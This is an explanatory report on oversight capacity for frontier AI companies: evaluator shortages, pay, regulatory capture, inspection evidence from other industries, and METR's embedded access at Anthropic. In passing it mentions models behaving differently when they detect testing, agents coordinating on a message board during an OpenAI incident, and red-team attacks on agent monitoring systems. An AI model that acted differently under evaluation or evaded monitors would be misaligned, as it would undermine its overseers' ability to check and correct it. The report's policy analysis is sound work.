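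The number of qualified people is hard to estimate. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If there were 36, each as large as METR, they would employ about 1,260 people, including administrators, though many are probably smaller. The Institute for Law & AI says the frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, but they work for the companies that need checking.

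New laws could require much more evaluation. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If the bill applied to two models at each of six developers, it would require 36 of these evaluations a year. If a thorough evaluation took 200 person-days, as in the earlier example of review deadlines, they would take 7,200 person-days, or about 33 full-time equivalents.

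Thirty-three people would be a very small profession, but METR employs only slightly more. Other states and countries would want evaluations too, perhaps from the same people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Training more may take longer than many supporters of such laws expect.

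Lawmakers can reduce the number of specialists needed by changing what auditors must assess. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. Experienced auditors could do much of that work. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would also have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. This requires someone who understands the risks, but it is more useful because a company can keep a promise that was too weak to begin with.

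Short deadlines make the shortage worse. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five working days before its release, but had only four. NPR notes that, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 working days are often necessary. An evaluation that requires 200 person-days takes ten people if they have 20 days, but 50 if they have four. Few evaluators could find 40 extra specialists for a week, so they do less testing, as SecureBio did.

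Even a well-staffed evaluator may not know how to test a model properly. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Hiring would ease the shortage of people who can run existing tests, but some of the work is research, and it is hard to predict how many researchers it would take to solve these problems.

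### What the remedies would cost

Governments have a harder problem than METR because they are short of both people and money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts the US testing centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

One remedy is a special pay scale. At the $445,000 salary OpenAI was advertising, the centre's annual budget of $10 million would pay for only 22 specialists. A hundred would cost $44.5 million in salaries. The Institute for Law & AI considers it prohibitively expensive to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and thinks existing pay ceilings probably make it impossible. But salaries for a hundred would take less than half of the $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre will need, so the ceilings may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

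Salaries are also only part of the cost of a post. AVERI, a research institute founded by OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage to promote independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 per person, though the money may have to last more than a year.

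A cheaper version would give higher pay only to people with the rarest skills. Paying 15 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost the centre $3 million a year, still almost a third of its present budget. The extra pay might be enough to hire people who already want to work in government but can't afford the pay cut.

Kratsios would rather talented people came for short tours of duty. This could appeal to researchers who don't want a government career, but each new arrival has to spend time learning the job. If that takes two months of a 12-month tour, the centre has to employ 12 people to get the work of ten. With two-year tours, it would need 11.

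Recruitment would also be continuous. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, so a centre that replaced 12 people a year would have three to six recruitments in progress at any time. Security clearances can add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take longer than a one-year tour.

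Existing rules also exclude many of the best candidates. One scheme for borrowing staff doesn't allow loans from for-profit companies, which rules out the frontier developers. Another lets an agency hire outside experts, but not for work its regular employees already do. Foreign researchers, who make up a significant part of the AI workforce in America, generally can't get clearances. The centre could avoid some of these problems by keeping classified work separate, so most evaluators wouldn't need a clearance.

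Governments could charge AI companies for oversight. An annual budget of $100 million, divided equally among five companies, would cost each $20 million. This would pay for salaries, but it wouldn't create new experts. METR already has access to more money than it can spend on staff.

Who chooses the overseer matters more than who pays. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. An AI company that picks its own auditor could do the same. If the government collected the fee and assigned the auditor, the company couldn't switch to a more lenient one, although it might still lobby for a smaller fee.

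Shared pools are a good way to use people with rare skills. Suppose three oversight bodies each need a virologist for 70 days a year. One full-time virologist, who works about 215 days after holidays and other absences, could serve all three. If each body hired its own, two thirds of each virologist's time would go unused. However, all three bodies may need the shared virologist in the same week, because developers often release competing models close together. A pool with two virologists would cost twice as much but handle these clashes much better.

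The Institute for Law & AI recommends a similar arrangement through contracts. An agency would agree on terms with several suppliers of cleared experts so that it could call on them quickly. It would keep other experts on retainer. The agreements take a long time to set up, so the agency has to make them before it needs anyone. It would also need staff who can tell a good expert from a bad one, which hiring managers often can't do in a technical field.

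The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits, train them together, and call them up in a crisis. They would get pay and job protection similar to what military reservists get. If a hundred reservists each trained for ten days a year, their pay would come to about $2 million, based on the daily equivalent of a $445,000 salary. Administration and clearances would add to that, but the corps would still cost far less than the $44.5 million for a hundred permanent specialists.

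The reserve is cheap because it does no routine work. It couldn't read alerts or test models before release, and its members would know little about a particular company when they arrived. Employers might also refuse to spare people in a crisis, when they would need them most. In an incident like the Hugging Face breach, the government couldn't use reservists from OpenAI to investigate their own employer, and OpenAI would have good reason to object to reservists from Google or Anthropic.

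Reserves and pools are therefore better as additions to a permanent team than as replacements for one. Irwin reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would phase in private auditors and have the government do some of the evaluation in the meantime. That would give auditors time to train people. But the government would be recruiting from the same small group as the auditors, and it would need at least a few permanent specialists from the start.

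### Hiring from the companies being checked

Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier companies. Barnes and Brundage both worked at OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess.

A former employee of an AI company knows which records exist and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense. But she may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to return. All of these can contribute to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

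METR has disclosed several such ties. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it accepts free access and computing credits from the companies. According to NPR, METR recognises that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

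The Hugging Face report shows how that incentive can affect an investigation. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and METR acknowledged that this influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

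Evaluators that sign contracts with the companies they check have a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A register could make financial ties easier to see if evaluators had to disclose them, but it couldn't remove personal ties without excluding many of the most capable people.

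Small bodies also risk losing staff to the companies. If a team has two biologists and a developer hires one, the team loses half its capacity in biology, and the developer gains someone who knows how the team tests the developer's models. A ban on joining an overseen company for a year after leaving would reduce this risk. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that restrictions on later work can deter people from even short periods of government service. Paying people during that year could make the ban less of a deterrent. For ten departures a year at $200,000 each, that would cost $2 million a year.

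## Do more inspectors make an industry safer?

Inspections can prevent injuries and make banks take fewer risks, but adding inspectors doesn't always help. In California, workplaces that received random safety inspections later had about 9 percent fewer injuries than similar workplaces. When a regulator in India doubled its inspections of some factories, those factories complied with pollution rules only slightly better. The effect seems to depend on which sites inspectors visit and what happens when they find a problem.

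### Why simple comparisons mislead

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the places they visit tend to have more accidents than the places they don't. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, studied 2,008 government inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico between 2003 and 2010. The platforms that received the largest teams went on to have the most accidents:

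| Inspectors on the visit | Number of visits | Visits that led to a full shutdown | Platforms with an accident or spill in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,396 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 509 | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 89 | 10.1% | 14.6% |
| 4 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 28.6% |

Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that the regulator sent larger teams to platforms it already thought were poor performers. This is a more likely explanation for the pattern in the last column than that inspectors cause accidents.

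Simple comparisons can also make inspections look more effective than they are. David Levine, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why in testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012). A workplace's injury rate usually drops soon after a sudden rise. If a serious accident prompts an inspection, people may credit the inspection with a decline in injuries that would have happened anyway.

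Levine also warned that inspections can raise the number of injuries companies record even if the workplace becomes safer, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller injury logs. In the late 1980s the US workplace safety regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

A lottery avoids the problem of inspectors choosing dangerous sites. If a regulator picks sites at random, the chosen sites are on average as dangerous as the rest, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the inspections. Where there was no lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changes the number of inspectors for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the sites are. Bad weather or an office move can do this.

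### Workplace safety in the United States

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In the *Science* article on which the testimony was based, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. They used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because an inspection gives a company no reason to change how it records claims.

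The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied, and they found no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales as a result.

Levine very roughly estimated that the injuries each inspection prevented over five years would have cost $230,000 in medical care and lost earnings. He based this on the 26 percent fall in injury costs. Using the 9.4 percent fall in the number of injuries instead would give about $83,000.

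The study only approximated a lottery, because Levine and colleagues didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw and lost, and had to find comparable ones themselves. The Department of Labor's review of its methods, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence as moderate. The study covers only companies with a single site. It also leaves out companies that became safer because they feared a visit, so inspectors may prevent more injuries than it measured.

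A larger study of the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), used a real lottery and covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates from 2001 to 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent limit for a convincing result.

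The 3 percent figure probably understates the effect of a visit. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces chosen for inspection, and within three years they had visited about a quarter of those not chosen. Correcting only for the missed inspections gives a 4 percent fall in serious injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

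*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, found a larger effect. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The estimate is higher partly because it covers a longer period, and probably partly because of how the researchers treated workplaces that weren't selected in the lottery but were inspected later. The smaller estimate is safer for planning because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

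### Doubling inspections in India

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, worked with researchers to test what more inspections would achieve. Their experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments.

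An early version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues reports that plants in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly better.

The extra visits probably did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that such a plant might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, which bore most of the costs of regulation. An ordinary plant that was cited may have had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

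The researchers then used a model of how the regulator and the plants behave to estimate what other inspection policies would have achieved. Visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. By that estimate, a regulator that added 100 random visits to 100 chosen ones would double its inspections but reduce pollution by only a third more than the chosen visits alone.

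It is harder to explain why random visits worked in California. One likely reason is that California's lottery included only dangerous industries, so even a random visit was partly targeted. California's comparison workplaces had also gone at least two years without an inspection, whereas the Indian experiment added visits to an existing programme. But many of the Indian plants were rarely inspected either, so this second difference can't be the whole explanation.

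The Indian regulator also could have chosen better which plants to inspect. Its staff knew enough to do better than random selection, but that is a low standard. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Choosing sites with better data

*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) reports that OSHA covers about 8 million US workplaces and can visit less than 1 percent of them, so its choice of sites matters a great deal. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of inspections at better-chosen workplaces.

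They compared sending OSHA inspectors where the agency expects the most injuries with sending them where it expects an inspection to prevent the most. Suppose one factory would have 20 injuries without an inspection, and a visit would prevent one of them, while another would have ten and a visit would prevent three. The first method would send an inspector to the first factory, but she would prevent more injuries at the second.

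OSHA's inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if the agency had chosen the workplaces where inspections prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This finding is useful because a regulator can predict injuries from ordinary records, but to learn how many injuries its inspections prevent, it has to select workplaces by something like a lottery.

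The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* also recommends this approach to tax and environmental agencies. However, the OSHA estimate comes from past data, and the method might have achieved less in practice. If companies learned that reported injuries attracted inspectors, some might report fewer injuries. A regulator would also be wise to keep some random visits, since they can reveal dangerous sites that its model misses and give every company some reason to expect an inspector.

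### A larger team on an oil platform

A regulator can also use extra inspectors to send more people on each visit. In 2011, about 55 inspectors were responsible for more than 3,000 production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, each of which needed an inspection at least once a year. In the sample Muehlenbachs and colleagues studied, inspectors went alone on about 70 percent of visits.

The inspectors travel by helicopter, and their office plans each day's visits before it knows whether they can fly everywhere. When high winds prevent flights to part of a district, the inspectors assigned there join colleagues flying to other platforms. Some platforms therefore receive a larger team only because the weather is bad elsewhere. Muehlenbachs and colleagues used differences in wind speed across one large district to separate these chance increases from the regulator's own choices about team size.

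An extra inspector led to more severe penalties. The most severe is a full shutdown, which stops all production until the operator fixes the problem. This costs a large platform more than $900,000 a day. The average visit resulted in 0.03 shutdowns, and an extra inspector added about 0.25.

More inspectors can notice more violations, and they may also be harder to influence. Government investigators reported that platform staff had made remarks about losing a bonus or a job to discourage inspectors from issuing violations. Inspectors can probably resist this pressure more easily when a colleague is present.

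Muehlenbachs and colleagues conclude that a regulator that wants more severe penalties should make fewer visits with larger teams. A visit by one inspector leads to 0.02 shutdowns on average, about a twelfth of what the same inspector adds by joining a team. But the estimate for joining a team is imprecise. The true increase could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.48 shutdowns, and at the low end the inspector would achieve no more in a team than on a separate visit.

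The benefit may also depend on team size. In a simpler analysis that did not use the weather, a second inspector made no clear difference to penalties, but a third did. Bad weather was especially likely to produce teams of three or more, so the main result is weak evidence for sending inspectors in pairs.

It isn't clear whether the larger teams made platforms safer. The best estimate is that an extra inspector prevented 0.12 accidents over the following year, slightly more than the average number of accidents per platform. But accidents were so rare that about 2,000 visits were too few for a precise estimate, and the data are consistent with an extra inspector preventing every accident or more than tripling the number.

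### Bank supervisors' time

Bank supervisors examine a bank's loans, funding and risk management, and can order changes. In the 1980s, an office that supervised American savings institutions, which mainly make home loans, moved to another city. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the office's 48 supervision staff left rather than relocate. Most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents had to monitor almost 500 institutions between them.

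Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions under this office made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

The local economy is unlikely to explain this. In a 2018 version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche found no such change at similar institutions with a different supervisor. The timing also fits. According to the 2017 version, the extra risk-taking stopped after the national regulator brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country, about two years after the losses.

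This is strong evidence that supervision matters, but the case is extreme. Comparing one field agent for every 250 institutions with a functioning office is little help in estimating what a well-staffed office would gain from ten more people. The departing staff also took their knowledge of the institutions with them, so the drop in headcount may account for only part of the damage.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a more ordinary difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank near the top of one district by size might rank only tenth in another, so the researchers estimated the effect of the extra attention by comparing similar banks with different ranks.

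The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile earnings, and industry downturns affected them less. They did not grow more slowly or make smaller profits. However, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) wrote in an article on an early version of the study that these banks' shares had lower returns as well as lower risk, so investors may have given up some gains.

Banks rarely fail, so the researchers had to measure risk instead of failures. Their method also assumes that being one of the largest banks in a district affects risk only through supervision. But these banks might be more careful for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations.

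In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used records of the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors worked to estimate the effect of supervision on bank risk. They found that more hours significantly reduced a bank's risk, and that a bank twice as large as another needed more hours, but less than twice as many.

Supervisors also have to take time from one bank to give more to another. After the 2008 financial crisis they moved hours to the largest banks, and Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this increased average risk across all banks. The shift may still have been right, since the failure of a very large bank can harm the whole economy. In an earlier article, Eisenbach (2016) explained that when many banks are in trouble at once, supervisors take time from small banks and keep the time they spend on large ones the same.

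These estimates depend on a mathematical model of how supervisors divide their time. If supervisors spend extra hours at a bank for reasons the model leaves out, such as concerns that don't appear in the data, the estimates of what those hours achieved could be wrong.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that mainly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Its managers had invested deposits in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

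The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, its supervision staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent, so assets per staff member rose by about 41 percent. The workload probably rose by less, because some of the growth was inflation and large banks need fewer hours of supervision per dollar of assets.

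Scheduled supervision hours for the bank itself fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even as the bank grew rapidly. Until 2021, its supervisory team consisted of about eight examiners who usually worked on smaller and simpler banks. The Federal Reserve had also doubled the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

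In March 2021 the team grew to 20 and found many more problems. It issued six formal findings about the bank's access to cash that November and three about its governance the following May. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

But the supervisors did not lower any of the bank's ratings until August 2022, 17 months after the team expanded. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In a letter introducing the full review, the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

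The delay had several causes. The bank's earlier ratings had been good, and staff hesitated to contradict them so soon. Regional supervisors had the authority to change a rating but usually sought agreement from staff in Washington first. Staff also told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect an informal enforcement action over its technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

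Critics of the Federal Reserve have used this history to argue that the Fed didn't need more power or rules. One critic testified to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners already had considerable tools but had focused too little on the core financial risks. He compared their work to management consulting.

The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), supports part of this criticism. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, but supervisors didn't consider that risk important until late 2022, so they never examined it thoroughly. They noticed weaknesses during three annual examinations but raised them with the bank only as advice. The review recommended guidance that would require supervisors to look at future risks and relevant financial indicators.

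Before 2021, a larger team might still have helped by examining interest-rate risk while the bank was smaller and had more time to change course. After 2021, the main problem, much as at OpenAI on 27 June, was that people had found warning signs and let the activity continue. The Federal Reserve cautions that it is difficult to say how much each cause contributed to a single failure.

### Where another inspector helps most

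The evidence is strongest for having at least a few inspectors. The savings institutions took more risks when their supervisors left and stopped when others arrived, and a single visit seems to have made Californian workplaces safer for years. A regulator with unexamined companies would probably do best to examine those first, if they are large or dangerous enough to justify a visit.

Once a regulator covers the most dangerous sites, better targeting can prevent more injuries than extra staff. Suppose the regulator makes 1,000 visits a year and each prevents 0.8 serious injuries, as in the cautious OSHA estimate. Hiring 10 percent more inspectors would prevent about 80 more injuries a year. Using better data to double the effect of the existing visits, which Johnson and colleagues suggest is possible, would prevent 800 more. A tenth of that improvement would prevent as many injuries as the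 new inspectors and might cost only the salaries of a few analysts.

Additional staff can still help by making teams large enough to resist pressure, or by giving a fast-growing company more attention before it becomes dangerous. But these benefits are harder to measure, and a regulator shouldn't treat more penalties as proof that an industry is safer.

Inspectors also need the authority to make companies change. Research described on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows that banks became less risky after public enforcement actions such as orders to stop a practice. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since supervisors tend to issue these orders when a bank is at its worst. But the citations in Gujarat and the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank suggest that problems can go uncorrected without effective enforcement. If every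 serious penalty needs approval from the same few officials, hiring more inspectors may only give those officials more problems to consider.

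## Does it help to have overseers on site who know the organisation?

Overseers who know an organisation well can spot things a visitor would miss, but they can get used to its problems or become reluctant to criticise people they see every day. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants for about 50 years, yet its inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed severe corrosion of the reactor until 2002. AI companies are now trying something similar. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. In November OpenAI agreed to narrower assessments by four organisations.

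### How familiarity helps and harms

An overseer who has watched a company for a year knows what a normal week looks like. If its agents usually finish an evaluation in two days, she will wonder why an evaluation has been running for five, while a visitor would have no reason to ask. She also knows whom to ask. An engineer who takes a week to answer a formal request may answer a quick question in the corridor.

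An on-site overseer who knows the organisation can also tell when a report leaves something out. A company largely decides what goes into the documents it sends to overseers, and predictable requirements are easy to satisfy on paper. If she knows the company has three monitoring systems, she will notice that a report covers only two.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed three visits to OpenAI to learn that "PHASEONE" was an agent. Someone who already worked there might have found this out sooner.

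But after a year, an overseer may also have stopped noticing some of the problems. If a monitor has raised a false alarm every Monday since she arrived, she may well ignore a real alarm that comes on a Monday.

An on-site overseer's relationships can also affect her judgement. Regulatory capture can be material, as when she goes easy on a company because she hopes it will hire her. It can also be cultural, when she comes to share the outlook of the people around her, especially if they have more prestige than she does. Outsiders have trouble detecting either kind, because on-site overseers usually have wide discretion over what to pursue and promise to keep much of what they learn confidential.

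### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

A resident inspector works for a regulator and is permanently based at the site she inspects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, started using them as a trial in 1974. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, they now work at operating power plants, reactors under construction and some fuel factories.

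Resident inspectors walk around the plant to check its equipment, watch maintenance and tests, and read the company's records of how it corrects faults. They also respond to events and receive allegations, for example from a worker who thinks a repair was unsafe. The NRC publishes their assessments every quarter.

Some features of the programme probably help limit capture. The NRC pays the inspectors, so they don't depend on the plant for their salaries. They are on a special pay scale and can get extra money for relocating and for staying in the job, which may make an offer from the plant less tempting. New inspectors train with experienced ones and visit several plants, so they can compare their own site with others.

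The NRC says its resident inspectors contribute directly to plant safety. This is the regulator's view of its own programme, and it is hard to test. Operating plants routinely have resident inspectors, so researchers have no obvious group of similar plants without them for comparison.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a large cavity in the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid, and over several years the acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it was not designed to hold back the pressure on its own. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

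The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while this was happening. They saw some of the signs, including boric acid deposits and air filters that kept clogging, but didn't recognise how serious the problem was.

The inspectors therefore knew the plant but lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret what they saw. The same deposits might have alarmed a corrosion expert who had never visited Davis-Besse. Habit may have contributed too, because a filter that clogs every few days can start to seem like a nuisance rather than a warning. The case resembles the one at OpenAI on 27 June, when responders found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue.

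Davis-Besse shows that an overseer can be on site for years and still miss a dangerous fault. This one failure can't show that resident inspectors are useless, because they may have prevented accidents elsewhere that nobody heard about since nothing happened. A regulator that relies on resident inspectors also needs specialists they can call, and the inspectors need to be in the habit of calling before they are sure that something is wrong.

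### Dedicated bank teams

Bank supervisors can know a company well without working in its building. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks).

These teams spent most of their time reading reports, some of which came daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. They also met people at every level of the company, from directors to specialists in a single business. Sometimes they examined one subject in depth, for instance if a report seemed incomplete.

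Regulators differ on whether such teams should be based at the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, has permanently stationed staff at large banks, while British regulators have tended not to. Bank supervisors have less need to be on site than someone inspecting a pipe, because they can read most of a bank's records from elsewhere.

The value of a team's local knowledge is difficult to measure. When one regional office that supervised savings institutions lost most of its staff in the 1980s, the institutions took more risks. The office lost people and local knowledge at the same time, so it is unclear how much each loss contributed. But the extra risk-taking stopped after examiners arrived from other parts of the country, and they presumably knew little about these institutions. Capable examiners can evidently help a lot without local knowledge when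 almost no one else is available.

Dedicated teams can also miss risks that spread between organisations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors looked closely at individual banks but neglected how one bank's problems could spread to others. After the crisis, they tested how each bank would cope with failures elsewhere and did more "horizontal" examinations, in which a team examines the same issue at several banks.

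METR has done something like a horizontal examination of AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and another later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new weaknesses. An evaluator who has seen two companies' monitors can tell one company that its rival has already fixed a problem, if her confidentiality agreements allow it.

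A dedicated team is expensive, so regulators reserve it for a few very important companies. Three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, depending on how one defines it. Giving each a team of 15 to 20 would take 45 to 120 people, compared with METR's entire staff of 35 in August 2026.

### Rotation and mixed teams

Regulators can limit capture by moving overseers to a different company every few years. A newcomer has fewer friends there and hasn't grown used to its problems. She can also reopen her predecessor's decisions without admitting a mistake of her own. Supervisory staff overseeing Silicon Valley Bank hesitated to contradict recent good ratings.

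Rotation loses working time while newcomers learn, as short tours of duty in government do. Suppose a new evaluator works at half speed for her first six months. She loses the equivalent of three months' work, which is an eighth of a two-year posting but only a twentieth of a five-year one. With two-year postings, a regulator would need about seven people to do the work of six experienced ones.

A common suggestion in bank supervision is to limit postings to five years, but AI companies change faster than banks. Half of what an evaluator learned about a company's training methods could be out of date after two years, so the regulator would lose less by moving her than a bank regulator would, though her knowledge of whom to ask would probably last longer.

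Staggering the moves also helps. If a regulator replaces all six members of a team at once, nobody on the new team will remember why the company promised to change a particular monitor. Replacing two people a year gives each a three-year posting and always leaves four who know the company.

The leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotates in one-year terms, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A year is short, but a leader who already works at OpenAI has less to learn than an outsider. For the same reason, she may bring fewer fresh ideas.

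A mixed team is another way to combine familiarity with a fresh view. The resident can explain what is usual at the site, and a visiting specialist can question whether it should be. A specialist who spent four weeks a year at each site could cover about ten. At Davis-Besse, this would have given a corrosion expert a chance to see the deposits, but only if she looked in the right place.

Regulators can also have colleagues review an overseer's conclusions, or ask one member of the team to argue against the rest. Unlike rotation, these measures keep the experienced overseer in place. But a reviewer who sees only the written conclusions cannot easily tell what the overseer left out.

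### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access inside an AI company as the company's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models, which can make their work less rigorous. Embedding is meant to solve this problem. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

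Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

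Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished information and then give the public their evidence and conclusions. It also wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what its own staff understand. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and should not hold shares in the company they assess.

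Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may matter as much as the laptops, because an evaluator can learn from documents which rules the company adopted but may need to ask an engineer whether anybody follows them.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

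Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
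- In the highest tier, which only METR has reached, they have similar rights to publish and access close to that of an employee.

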